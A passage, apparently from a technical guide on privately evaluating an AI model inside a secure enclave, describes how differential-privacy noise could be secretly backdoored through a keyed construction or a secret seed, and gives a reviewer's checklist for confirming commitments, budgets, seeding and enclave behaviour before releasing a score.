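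Someone could also plant a flaw deliberately. In *GPM*, Sun and He (2025) construct noise that no practical test can distinguish from Gaussian noise without a secret key. Whoever has the key can work out which of two neighbouring datasets produced the result. Their construction needs a result with many numbers, so it does not work on a single score. But a programmer could use a cruder trick on a single score, seeding the generator with a number that only the programmer knows, and every test of the output would still pass. Only reading the code, and checking that the enclave runs it, can rule this out.

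### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer should approve the release only after confirming all of the following:

- Both sides committed to the items, the model and the scoring code before either saw a result, and every commitment includes a random number.
- The signed agreement states epsilon, the total budget and the released score that triggers action.
- Someone independent of the host rebuilt the software and got the fingerprint that the enclave reports.
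- Every item score lies between 0 and 1, and one item's result cannot affect another's.
- Both sides contribute to the seed, and the sampler draws whole numbers of the right size without multiplying them afterwards.
- No log, error message or running time reveals the noise or the exact score, and the reviewer knows who may receive the exact score.
- The reviewer switched the enclave off halfway through a rehearsal, and the charge stayed in the log.
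- The reviewer restarted the enclave from an old copy, and it refused to exceed the remaining budget.
- Both sides receive the score at the same moment, and the agreement says what happens if no score arrives.
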